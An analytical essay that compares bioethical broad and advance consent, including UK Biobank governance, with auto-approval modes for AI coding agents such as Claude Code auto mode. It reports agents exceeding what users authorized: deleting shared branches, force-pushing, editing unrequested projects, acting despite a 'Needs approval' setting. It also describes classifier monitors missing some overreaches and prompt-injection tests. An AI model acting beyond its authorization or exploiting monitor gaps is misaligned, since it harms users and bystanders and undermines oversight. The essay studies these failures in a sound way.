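# Broad and advance consent in bioethics as models for auto-approving AI agents

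## What consent requires and what auto-approval hands over

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running other software. Agents edit code, send email and manage files, and some of these actions are hard to reverse. Many agent products ask the user before taking consequential actions, and many also have a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Auto-approval here means any such setting.

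A user who switches on auto-approval gives permission in advance for actions that nobody has listed. Medicine has long dealt with similar permissions. People who give blood or tissue to a biobank, which stores samples for research, agree to studies that no one has designed yet. People who sign an advance directive leave instructions for when they can no longer decide for themselves, possibly because of an illness they did not foresee. Bioethicists have argued for decades over whether such permissions are valid and what safeguards they need. Much of that debate also applies to AI agents, though imperfectly.

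### From a request to an action

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine a language model with other components to call and execute external tools. A tool might be a file editor, a command line or a mail service. The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call, an instruction that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding program runs the call and passes the output back to the model, which writes the next call. A single request can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and the user has written none of those actions.

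Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's programming agent, includes an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a version-control system. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

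A permission prompt pauses this process after the model has written a call and before the program runs it, so that the user can allow or deny the action. A prompt would have shown the user the delete command in time to stop it, though they might not have read it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue is the main reason that products offer ways around the prompt.

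One way to auto-approve an agent's actions is an allow rule, which is stored and lets a named kind of action, such as running a code formatter, run without a prompt. Bypass mode goes much further, removing the prompts without adding another reviewer. Review by a second model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, falls between the two, with the model allowing or blocking actions for the user. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended towards extremes, with either frequent prompts or an automated process that the user had little control over.

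### What a patient does by consenting

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a systematic review, lists the usual five conditions of informed consent. The person must have the capacity to decide. The researcher must disclose the relevant facts, including the purpose, risks and alternatives. The person must understand those facts and how they bear on their own situation. The choice must be voluntary, which rules out coercion. Finally, the person must make a decision, an act that authorizes what will happen.

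Philosophers disagree about how much of this is strictly necessary. Some think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the patient doesn't take it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Legal tests of adequate disclosure have variously required whatever doctors conventionally mention, whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, or whatever the particular patient would want to know given their own values. The demands also rise with the stakes. A routine blood draw needs very little procedure, while risky or invasive treatment needs a great deal, as does treatment by an unsupervised practitioner with conflicting interests. It would therefore be unreasonable to hold an agent to all five conditions each time it opens a file, but deleting other people's work is closer to surgery and calls for more procedure.

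Consent waives a claim. A patient has a claim against the surgeon not to be cut, and by consenting gives up that claim for this operation. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, describe consent as a way to set aside obligations, prohibitions and rights under specific, controlled conditions. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, a later handbook entry, stresses that the underlying rights stay in place and that the person only makes a limited exception for certain people to do certain things. For example, a patient who consents to surgery on an ear keeps every claim against surgery on a leg.

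A computer user likewise has a claim that others not delete or publish their files, and makes some exception to that claim by switching on auto-approval. Even if a program cannot owe anyone a duty, the company that supplies it and the people who deploy it can, which is enough to begin the comparison.

A patient consents to what happens to their own body, whereas an agent often acts on things that belong to several people. On Manson's account, a person can typically waive only the duties that others owe to them. If a branch on the server holds a colleague's unfinished work, the user may be technically able to delete it and still have no standing to waive the colleague's claim. No approval setting can give the user that standing, however carefully they read its description. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the same problem about bystanders, who are affected by the actions of an agent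 they have never dealt with.

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) applies consent theory to AI. It derives criteria for valid consent from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and its examples include hospital treatment. One criterion is that the person consenting gives full or adequate attention. The medical list has no separate entry for attention, but approval fatigue reduces it. A user who clicks through a prompt without reading it may therefore consent to that particular action in form but hardly in substance. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that generative AI systems, in their use of personal data, strain three assumptions behind traditional consent in medicine and research: specificity, foreseeability and reversibility. No full comparison of approval settings with biobank consent and advance directives seems to have been published, so the parallels have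 had none of the testing that the bioethics has.

### What did the user authorize?

Philosophers call the set of actions that a consent makes permissible its scope. A well-known argument holds that this scope is usually smaller than people assume. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, observes that people always consent to an action under some description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to other descriptions, even closely related ones. In particular, it does not transfer to a proposal's logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific aspects. A patient who consents to a genetic test may not have consented to receive bad news if nobody explained what a positive result would mean.

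The user agreed to an action described as "clean up old branches". By O'Neill's argument, that agreement does not automatically extend to more specific aspects of the action, such as deleting these particular branches from the server, or to its causal consequences, such as a colleague losing a week's work.

This account is incomplete, because every action has features that the person consenting never thought about. Manson imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood, unaware that the syringe was made in Scotland. The patient never agreed to a Scottish syringe, but the clinician does nothing wrong by using one. Manson therefore separates what people agree to from what they permit. To permit an action, a person needs to know that it is of a type that would breach their rights if done without consent, and to intend an exception for that type. Piercing someone's skin is an action of this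 type, but using Scottish equipment is not.

So the user did not need to know the name of each branch or the exact command. But the user did need to know that the deletion would reach shared work, because people may not destroy shared work without permission. Users can also make other details matter by mentioning them, just as a patient with a phobia of Scottish objects could rule out the Scottish syringe by speaking up. Here, the user could have ruled out deletions on the server by saying "Leave the server alone."

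The user said nothing of the kind, and users usually don't. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, holds that scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret the consent. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* compares this view with two others. If scope depended on the user's intentions alone, a user who was thinking only of local branches would have authorized nothing on the server. If it depended on successful communication, the agent would also have had to understand the intention correctly. Dougherty rejects both views because the public meaning of words can override private intentions. In Woodard's example, a host who says "bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever has still permitted the guest to bring their labrador.

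Dougherty instead proposes a principle of due diligence. An action is within scope if reliable evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent as covering it. The relevant evidence includes anything the recipient had a duty to find out. How much support is sufficient depends partly on how harmful a misunderstanding would be. On this principle, the deletion looks clearly out of scope because the request was vague, the loss could have been permanent, and the agent could have asked the user in seconds. Anthropic gives much the same reasons for saying that auto mode would block the command.

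Woodard complains that the principle is extremely demanding and offers little guidance in real cases where people disagree about which interpretation was reasonable. The recipient must weigh conventions, context, shared history and personality together. That seems right, and the principle is no easier for software to apply. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, its reviewing model correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user said covered the action.

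### From specific to blanket consent

Bioethicists distinguish types of consent by how much they cover. Specific consent covers one described study, treatment or action. Broad consent covers a limited range of future uses, not yet specified, under stated oversight. Blanket consent covers future uses without restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of the clinical equivalent of blanket consent, in which a patient agrees to whatever the physician thinks appropriate.

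Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. Broad consent still has limits. In Manson's example, a biobank donor who agrees to future research has not permitted the sale of their data or its use by the police. Whether the donor has given *informed* consent is a separate, disputed question, because informed consent requires specific information as well as permission.

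Lay people seem to judge consent more valid when the donor has received more specific information. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* describes an experiment in which participants rated the validity of a fictional donor's consent on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.49 when the donor had received specific information, 5.79 with broad information and 4.87 with none, which is still above the midpoint. The experiment varied what the donor was told, not what researchers were allowed to do, so it supports the scale of consent only indirectly.

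Approving a permission prompt is specific consent, and using bypass mode is close to blanket consent. Allow rules can fall almost anywhere between the two, and their wording is a poor guide to how much they permit. A rule that permits any Python command appears to cover a single tool, but a Python script can do nearly anything the user's account can do. Anthropic drops such rules when a user enters auto mode because they would let the most damaging commands run without review. Auto mode resembles broad consent in that the user permits a range of actions and a classifier screens individual ones, but this resemblance doesn't show that a classifier is an adequate substitute for an ethics committee.

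### Disclosure, decision and withdrawal

Two equally broad permissions can differ greatly in how well they protect the person who gave them. Whether the permission is a biobank form or an agent's settings, the differences lie in what was disclosed, who decides about particular uses, and how the person can withdraw.

A company cannot disclose agent actions it has not foreseen. Medicine accepts a similar limit, since side effects that science has yet to discover do not prevent informed consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a company can disclose the kinds of overreach it has already seen, meaning actions beyond what users asked for or authorized, and it can say who or what reviews the agent's actions. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking when set to "Needs approval", and in one test it created an email draft that way.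 A user who had read that label would have been misinformed about who was deciding whether the agent acted.

The user, a stored rule, another model or a committee may decide on a particular use, but in bypass mode the agent itself decides whether to act. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concludes that a permission system should distinguish the actions available to an agent from what the user requested. In the old-branches case, for example, the agent had the technical access to delete branches from the server, but that access did not show whether the user wanted them deleted.

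Medical consent is unusually easy to withdraw. A patient who agreed to an invasive procedure can still refuse it, whereas someone who sold a car cannot reclaim it after changing their mind. Refusing also requires less of a person than consenting does. *Contentment is not consent*, an article on disabled people's liberty, argues that an objection has moral and legal force even when the person objecting could not have given valid consent. By analogy, a user who types "stop" should not have to show that they understood what the agent was doing.

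Agent systems support revocation less consistently. Of the 21 permission systems, mostly research proposals, that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other proposals turned a user's one-off decisions into standing policy with no way to reverse it, so specific consent became broad consent without the user asking for it. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder, short of uninstalling the app. Even immediate revocation only prevents further actions, so if the agent has already deleted files, the user needs a backup to restore them.

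## Claude Code's move from asking each time to approving by default

In early 2026, Claude Code asked its users before almost every action that could change something. By late August, new sessions on most paid plans started in auto mode, in which a second model approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic published test results when it introduced auto mode and again when it made auto mode the default, so readers can examine what users gained and what they gave up.

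### From an option to the default

Under the old default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and every shell command, an instruction given directly to the operating system. Anthropic called this a safe default in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but noted that it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. To do that, users could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what commands can reach, though they had to configure each new capability. They could also use bypass mode, which skips permission checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a person starting their first interactive session in bypass mode sees a warning and must accept responsibility for actions taken without those checks. If they decline, the program closes.

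Anthropic added auto mode in March as another option. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was available on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. Developers then had to enable it themselves, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode without users having to choose it. Hall's *PSA* (2026), a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac, confirmed the switch that day. People who had never set a default received a notice in the product, while those who had set a different one kept it, though they might see a single question about changing it. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, as did people who use Claude Code through Anthropic's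 programming interface or a cloud provider. That exception has since narrowed, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from release 2.1.283 interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. The change extends auto mode to many people who do not write code, but the test data Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code.

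The user's organization can also choose the mode. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. But Claude Code ignores an auto mode setting in a project's own files, so someone who shares code cannot turn off approval prompts for people who download it.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect afterwards through version control. Sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, are exceptions. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, calls to outside services and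 changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of the tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removed the output because it can contain hostile text from web pages and files. A separate check scans that text before the agent reads it. Because of these omissions, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

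Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, without any of the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This would be expected if an action's legitimacy depends on the user's consent. The same deletion can be legitimate or a violation depending on what the user said, and a reviewer who doesn't know that has to refuse it in both cases.

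Review happens in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

Under the classifier's instructions, what the user asked for is authorized, and anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the blocking rules into hard and soft denies. Soft denies cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history on a server. A written exception can lift a soft deny, and so can the user, but only with a message that directly and specifically describes the action. To allow a force-push, the user would have to write something like "force-push this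 branch", because "clean up the repo" is too general.

O'Neill's argument about descriptions supports the same conclusion. Auto mode in effect requires specific consent for the most destructive actions and only much broader consent for the rest, which seems a reasonable division.

Hard denies go further, because the classifier is designed never to approve them, whatever the user asks. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so they can still waive their own claim, but not through a remark in conversation. Organizations can add further hard denies. Users who write their own list can also drop the built-in rule, so it applies by default but may not apply in every installation.

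People can also narrow their permission in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that some condition for lifting it has been met. However, Claude Code doesn't store these restrictions as rules, so a restriction may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Only a deny rule guarantees that the action stays blocked.

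After a block, the agent receives the denial with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the boundary. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the permission prompts back. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, the action does not run and the agent continues with other work. Users can review blocked actions and approve a retry, but since release 2.1.208 most sessions give the reason only as "Blocked by classifier". A user who doesn't know why an action was blocked will find it hard to decide whether to permit it. Michael and Roesner criticize commercial reviewing models for this lack of transparency.

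Agents can also pass parts of a task to other agents. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it were a user's message, so anything in it would look authorized. Claude Code therefore reviews the instruction at handover. This check serves a similar purpose to the principle that a surgeon cannot expand what a patient agreed to by passing the patient to a colleague.

Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. This fits poorly with Dougherty's principle of due diligence, because asking is usually the easiest way to find out what someone meant, and auto mode leaves the classifier to infer it instead.

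### Seventeen percent of overreaches

Anthropic's March test included 52 actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions and that went beyond what the user had authorized. An employee had refused the action at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode's classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and all the cases came from one company's staff.

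In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. In one example, it treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes awaiting review) as permission to force-push, which the request did not mention. In another, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the user had consented to the consequences.

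These errors concern the scope of consent. The first is to treat agreement to a goal as agreement to a means, as if a patient who wanted to be rid of back pain had agreed to an operation. The second is to treat consent given on one occasion as consent for the next. Under Dougherty's principle, the force-push is outside the scope of consent for the same reasons as the deletion of the old branches.

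The classifier's first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the same actions, but the second stage then approved some that the first had blocked. The longer reasoning that helps the classifier approve legitimate requests also leads it to infer permission the user never gave. Anthropic reports that rewording the instructions hasn't fixed this without doing more harm than good. The built-in rule for destructive version-control commands now requires the user to have named both the operation and its target, which addresses this mistake. Anthropic's August results do not include a repeat of this test, so it is unclear how much the rule helps.

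In March, Anthropic considered 17% a large improvement for people who would otherwise bypass permissions, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. It intended auto mode for the first group and for tasks where careful review isn't worth the effort, but the August default covered both groups.

### How carefully people review

By August Anthropic had evidence that the second group was small. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably safe, so that figure proves little by itself. But when Claude presented a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, the software consultant Vonk (2026) argues that the 97% is meaningful because of this contrast. Plans are also more likely to need changes than routine commands, though, so attention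 alone doesn't explain the gap.

Many users had already reduced the number of prompts they saw. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The most direct evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

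Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and another 800 that testers approved. It missed 116 commands in all. Adding a human reviewer who made the same choices as the testers would have caught only 6 of these, or about one in twenty.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. The drop could also partly reflect differences between people, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the timing.

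A bigger limitation is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read. I expect real users would do better than 13.6%, but probably still fall far short of 89%.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the March misses mostly involved judging what the user had authorized. A high score on clearly dangerous commands is weak evidence of accuracy in judging authorization.

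Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the testers, these users were working on their own projects. But auto mode was still optional, and people who chose it may have had different habits or safer tasks. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions and do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

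### Codex and outside tests

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. When Michael and Roesner examined it in May and June 2026, it was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. While on, it covered every tool in the session, so users could not keep manual approval for some of them. Codex's Full Access mode roughly corresponds to Claude Code's bypass mode.

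Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review and 19.03% under Full Access. However, the Claude models resisted almost as well in bypass mode, where an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so the comparison mostly measures the underlying models. The Codex results are better evidence that a reviewer helps, since attacks succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review than without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and that release may have changed them.

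Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic, using synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and some of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Both tests concern hostile or deliberately extreme behaviour, so they provide little evidence about an agent that is trying to help but misjudges what it is permitted to do.

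*Ajar* (2026), an independent study of agent defences, comes closer to the question of consent. It prompted the agent to propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. When the instruction was in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every proposed call. The classifier evidently gives great weight to an explicit request, as its rules require. It protects users much more against actions they did not ask for than against requests they will regret. The study could score only the calls that the agent was willing to make. Another independent comparison, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), ran auto mode's rules with a different company's model as the classifier, so it tests the rules more than the product people use.

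### What is allowed and what the user intended

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

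Participants probably overstate their care in self-reports like these, but their answers suggest that they pay more attention to some requests than to others. They said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). The participants volunteered, partly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers generally.

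Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files. A permission system that checks only whether the agent may write to a folder would not have prevented either problem.

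Refusals cause a similar problem. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may want it to avoid only that file, or to give up any approach that needs the password. The study recommends letting users say which they mean. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. In March, auto mode's classifier made a related mistake when it treated one earlier approval as permission for a new action.

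*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Anthropic customers who set their own limits on auto mode. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses it for all his coding but checks each action when Claude reviews a colleague's work for him. A manager at Garner Health has configured it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns it off when working on live infrastructure, and says that "you're still responsible for what happens." All three still require approval for each action when a mistake could affect other people, and a user cannot waive those people's claims through an approval setting. Anthropic selected these customers, so their satisfaction with auto mode is weak evidence about users in general.

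### If nobody was reading the prompts

If most approvals were habitual, perhaps they were never real consent, and users lost little when the prompts were removed. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observed in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking, which wasn't safe either. In an experiment with 113 people, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly found that most of the overreach happened after a person had approved it.

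The argument is strong for the fiftieth prompt of a long session. When people refuse only one dangerous command in twenty, their approval is almost no evidence of what they want, and it barely counts as consent by Singh's criterion of adequate attention.

The argument is weaker for the prompts that people do read. If practitioners look more closely at deletions and unexpected requests, removing all routine prompts also removes some decisions that users were really making. Another view is that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for consent. On that view, even an unread prompt gave users a say, just as an unread hospital form gives patients one.

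The failure of case-by-case approval as a form of consent does not make auto mode valid. A hospital that discovers its patients don't read consent forms has a reason to write better forms, but it still needs consent to operate. The August results support the view that auto mode protects users' interests, probably better than their own clicking does for many users. But someone else can protect a person's interests without that person's authorization. If users have authorized the classifier to decide for them, they must have done so when they entered auto mode.

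### Whether a default can be an authorization

Vonk had switched to auto mode by June and considered any resulting damage his own responsibility, but he points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. A user who missed the notice in August made no decision about auto mode, and the usual conditions of informed consent require one. They also didn't permit anything on Manson's account, which requires an intention to make an exception, because someone who believes the prompts will still appear has no such intention.

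The natural reply is that Anthropic tells users about the change and lets them reverse it. In a terminal, a notice with a link to the documentation appears at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode by default. The status bar shows the current mode, Shift+Tab switches back to manual approval, and one line in a settings file makes that switch permanent. Silence can count as agreement when people know they have a choice and can easily refuse. A programmer who reads the notice and keeps using auto mode for a month has plausibly agreed to it. Programmers also still write each request themselves, and the default changes only who interprets those requests.

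This reply depends on people reading the notice, even though the default is justified on the grounds that they don't read prompts. Both could be true, since a single notice is easier to take in than the fiftieth prompt. But Anthropic has published no figures on how many users read or understood the notice, and its other findings are not encouraging.

A default that hands decisions to someone else needs more advance authorization than manual approval, which needed little because it left each decision with the user. It therefore matters less that nobody chose the old default either.

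Anthropic already uses a stronger procedure than a notice in two places. Bypass mode requires users to accept responsibility before they start, and people who had set a different default may be asked directly whether to switch to auto mode. Those who had never set a default received only the notice, although they are the users least likely to have thought about permissions. Asking them the same one-time question would have taken a few seconds each and produced an actual decision.

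The October extension strengthens the case for asking, because many people who use the other Claude apps have never seen a terminal and may not know what kinds of action a connected app can take. The announcement does improve on the chatbot's misleading "Needs approval" label in one respect, because the company openly discloses the automated reviewer and users can therefore decide to refuse it.

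## UK Biobank and consent to a system of oversight

People who donate to a biobank leave decisions about future studies to its overseers, much as users of auto mode leave decisions about unlisted actions to a reviewer. UK Biobank, a British charity, holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010 when they were 40 to 69 years old. They could not know which studies would use their data, so they agreed to a general purpose and relied on the charity to decide which studies served it. Scientists have since cited the data in more than 18,000 papers, according to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026). The oversight failed in April 2026, when the volunteers' health data was offered for sale, which raises the question of what this kind of consent is worth after such a failure.

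### What the volunteers agreed to

Each volunteer went to an assessment centre, answered questions about their health and habits, gave biological samples, and agreed to let the charity follow their health through their medical records. In its June review of the April incident, UK Biobank (2026) describes the consent as open to university and company researchers anywhere in the world, for health-related research in the public interest. The consent covers use after a volunteer's death, and about 57,000 volunteers have since died.

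UK Biobank explained in its 2007 Ethics and Governance Framework that nobody could anticipate all the future uses of the data, so it asked volunteers to consent to research in general rather than to particular studies. For example, no leaflet from 2007 could have described in any detail the sequencing of every volunteer's whole genome, which funders paid for in 2019, about a decade after most volunteers had given blood.

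Somebody has to decide what a purpose as loose as "the public interest" allows. UK Biobank's staff first check that an institution has a record of health research and is not under sanctions, and they check each researcher's background. The institution then describes its project for review by an Access Committee led by the charity's board. Ethox, an ethics centre in Oxford, also reviews applications, and the Access Committee refers some of them to an ethics advisory committee or a panel of participants. An approved institution signs a contract, normally for three years, that forbids it from passing the data on.

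Approved projects do not need separate approval from a research ethics committee, because UK Biobank holds a general approval that covers them. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* explains that ethics committees scrutinise how biobanks are designed and run, while researchers apply directly to the biobank for data. The charity's own bodies therefore examine the individual studies, within a system that an outside body has examined.

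The charity's review of studies has also become less specific over the years. At first, researchers received particular datasets to answer a question they had stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017 the Access Committee changed its policy to allow exploratory projects, in which researchers search a wide range of data without a fixed hypothesis. Genetic research often needs this freedom, but it means that researchers now make part of the choice of uses that volunteers had left to the committee. If a volunteer who joined in 2008 expected the committee to weigh each use, that expectation was less accurate ten years later.

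### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

Volunteers may leave at any time without giving a reason, and UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. Under "no further contact", it stops sending letters and emails but keeps using the person's data and collecting new health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting new records. Under "no further use", it removes the person's data and samples from all future research and destroys the samples it still holds. About 10,000 people have asked UK Biobank not to contact them, and about 2,000 have withdrawn fully.

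All three levels apply to the whole study. A participant who objects to one project, or to one kind of company, must either accept it or withdraw from everything else too.

Even after a full withdrawal, UK Biobank cannot remove a person's data from finished analyses or easily retrieve copies. Until 2024, researchers could download data to their own computers, and more than 4,000 projects received data this way. Their contracts required them to delete the files when the project ended, but UK Biobank reports that about 700 institutions with expired contracts have not confirmed that they did. The charity has mostly enforced these contracts with reminders, so a person who withdraws today has to rely on those institutions to have complied.

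### Can a person give informed consent to a committee?

The Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason raised the main objection to this kind of consent in 2004, when Iceland was planning a national database of health records. He argued that the more general consent is, the less informed it is. He preferred to say that people authorize the use of their data.

*From consent to authorization* (Hofmann 2024) lists what Árnason wanted people to be told before they authorize anything: what information the database stores and who can see it, how it protects privacy and links to other data, who regulates the research, and what the foreseeable risks are. The researchers would then keep them informed. People could also withdraw from particular projects at any time, which is more than UK Biobank offers.

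Mark Sheehan replied in 2011 that a person can give informed consent to a governance arrangement and let it decide. On this view, the person needs information about the arrangement. For example, someone who hires a manager to invest their savings should know the manager's instructions, fees and record, but nobody would call them uninformed for being unable to name the shares the manager will buy next year.

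Sheehan seems right that people who give more general consent know less about the individual studies but don't have to know less about the decision they are making. If they are deciding to let a committee choose the studies, the relevant facts are about the committee. Árnason's objection still succeeds against a form that mentions "future research" without naming anyone who will judge it, because the form then describes no arrangement for the signer to understand. The objection also has some force if the arrangement changes after people sign, as UK Biobank's did when it began to approve exploratory projects, since participants could expect to be told about such a change, as an investor would.

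In *Broadening consent* (2009), Hofmann had already rejected four arguments for broad consent: that the research is very beneficial, that the risk is low, that broad consent fits current practice, and that it respects people's autonomy. He has good reason to reject the first three, since they don't bear on whether anyone has consented. Great benefits and small risks might justify using samples without asking, and a common practice can still be wrong. But the appeal to autonomy does bear on consent, and Sheehan's case depends on it. If someone wants to support medical research and is content for a committee to choose the studies, requiring separate consent for each study overrides a decision they were entitled to make.

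Defenders of broad consent usually attach conditions to it. In 2006, Hansson, Helgesson and colleagues proposed a well-known set, which required that researchers handle data safely, that donors can withdraw, and that an ethics board approves every new study. Helgesson later published a fuller defence of broad consent. Hofmann objects that such criteria are either too strict to allow any research or too weak to deal with the real difficulties. The first objection seems overstated, because biobanks with such rules have supported thousands of studies. The second is more convincing. UK Biobank allows withdrawal, but with limited effect, and an ethics committee approves the biobank rather than each study, so UK Biobank would not meet the 2006 conditions if they were read strictly.

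In his later article, Hofmann argues that broad consent is not consent at all, since donors cannot understand uses that nobody has described, and that "authorization" is the more honest term. This part of the argument doesn't succeed, because informed consent is a kind of authorization on Faden and Beauchamp's standard definition, which he cites. The "conditioned authorization" that he and his colleagues propose also still requires understanding, competence and voluntariness, though less strictly. If a looser understanding is enough for valid authorization, it is hard to see why it can't be enough for valid consent to a system of oversight.

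Hofmann's list of things that people must know still holds, particularly its last item. Besides the legal status of the material, the risks, the links to other data and the conditions for new research, he requires a plan for what happens if somebody breaks the terms. The plan must cover who is responsible for preventing breaches and how they will handle and compensate for one. In his view, the authorization is not valid without such a plan. This is a strong claim, but anyone who relies on a system in place of specific information has good reason to ask what happens when it fails.

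Donors may see consent as the start of a relationship rather than a single decision, as participants did in focus groups held by Thompson and colleagues (2025). This view is closer to Árnason's idea of a continuing dialogue than to a signature in 2007, and people who hold it will judge a biobank largely by what it does after they sign.

### Insurers and an old promise

UK Biobank's rules were disputed well before anyone broke into its data. In November 2023 The Observer reported that the charity had given data several times to companies that serve the insurance industry. The charity had promised in its early public material that insurers would not receive even anonymised data. UK Biobank answered that it had made this promise before recruitment began, and that participants had agreed to health-related research by commercial organisations.

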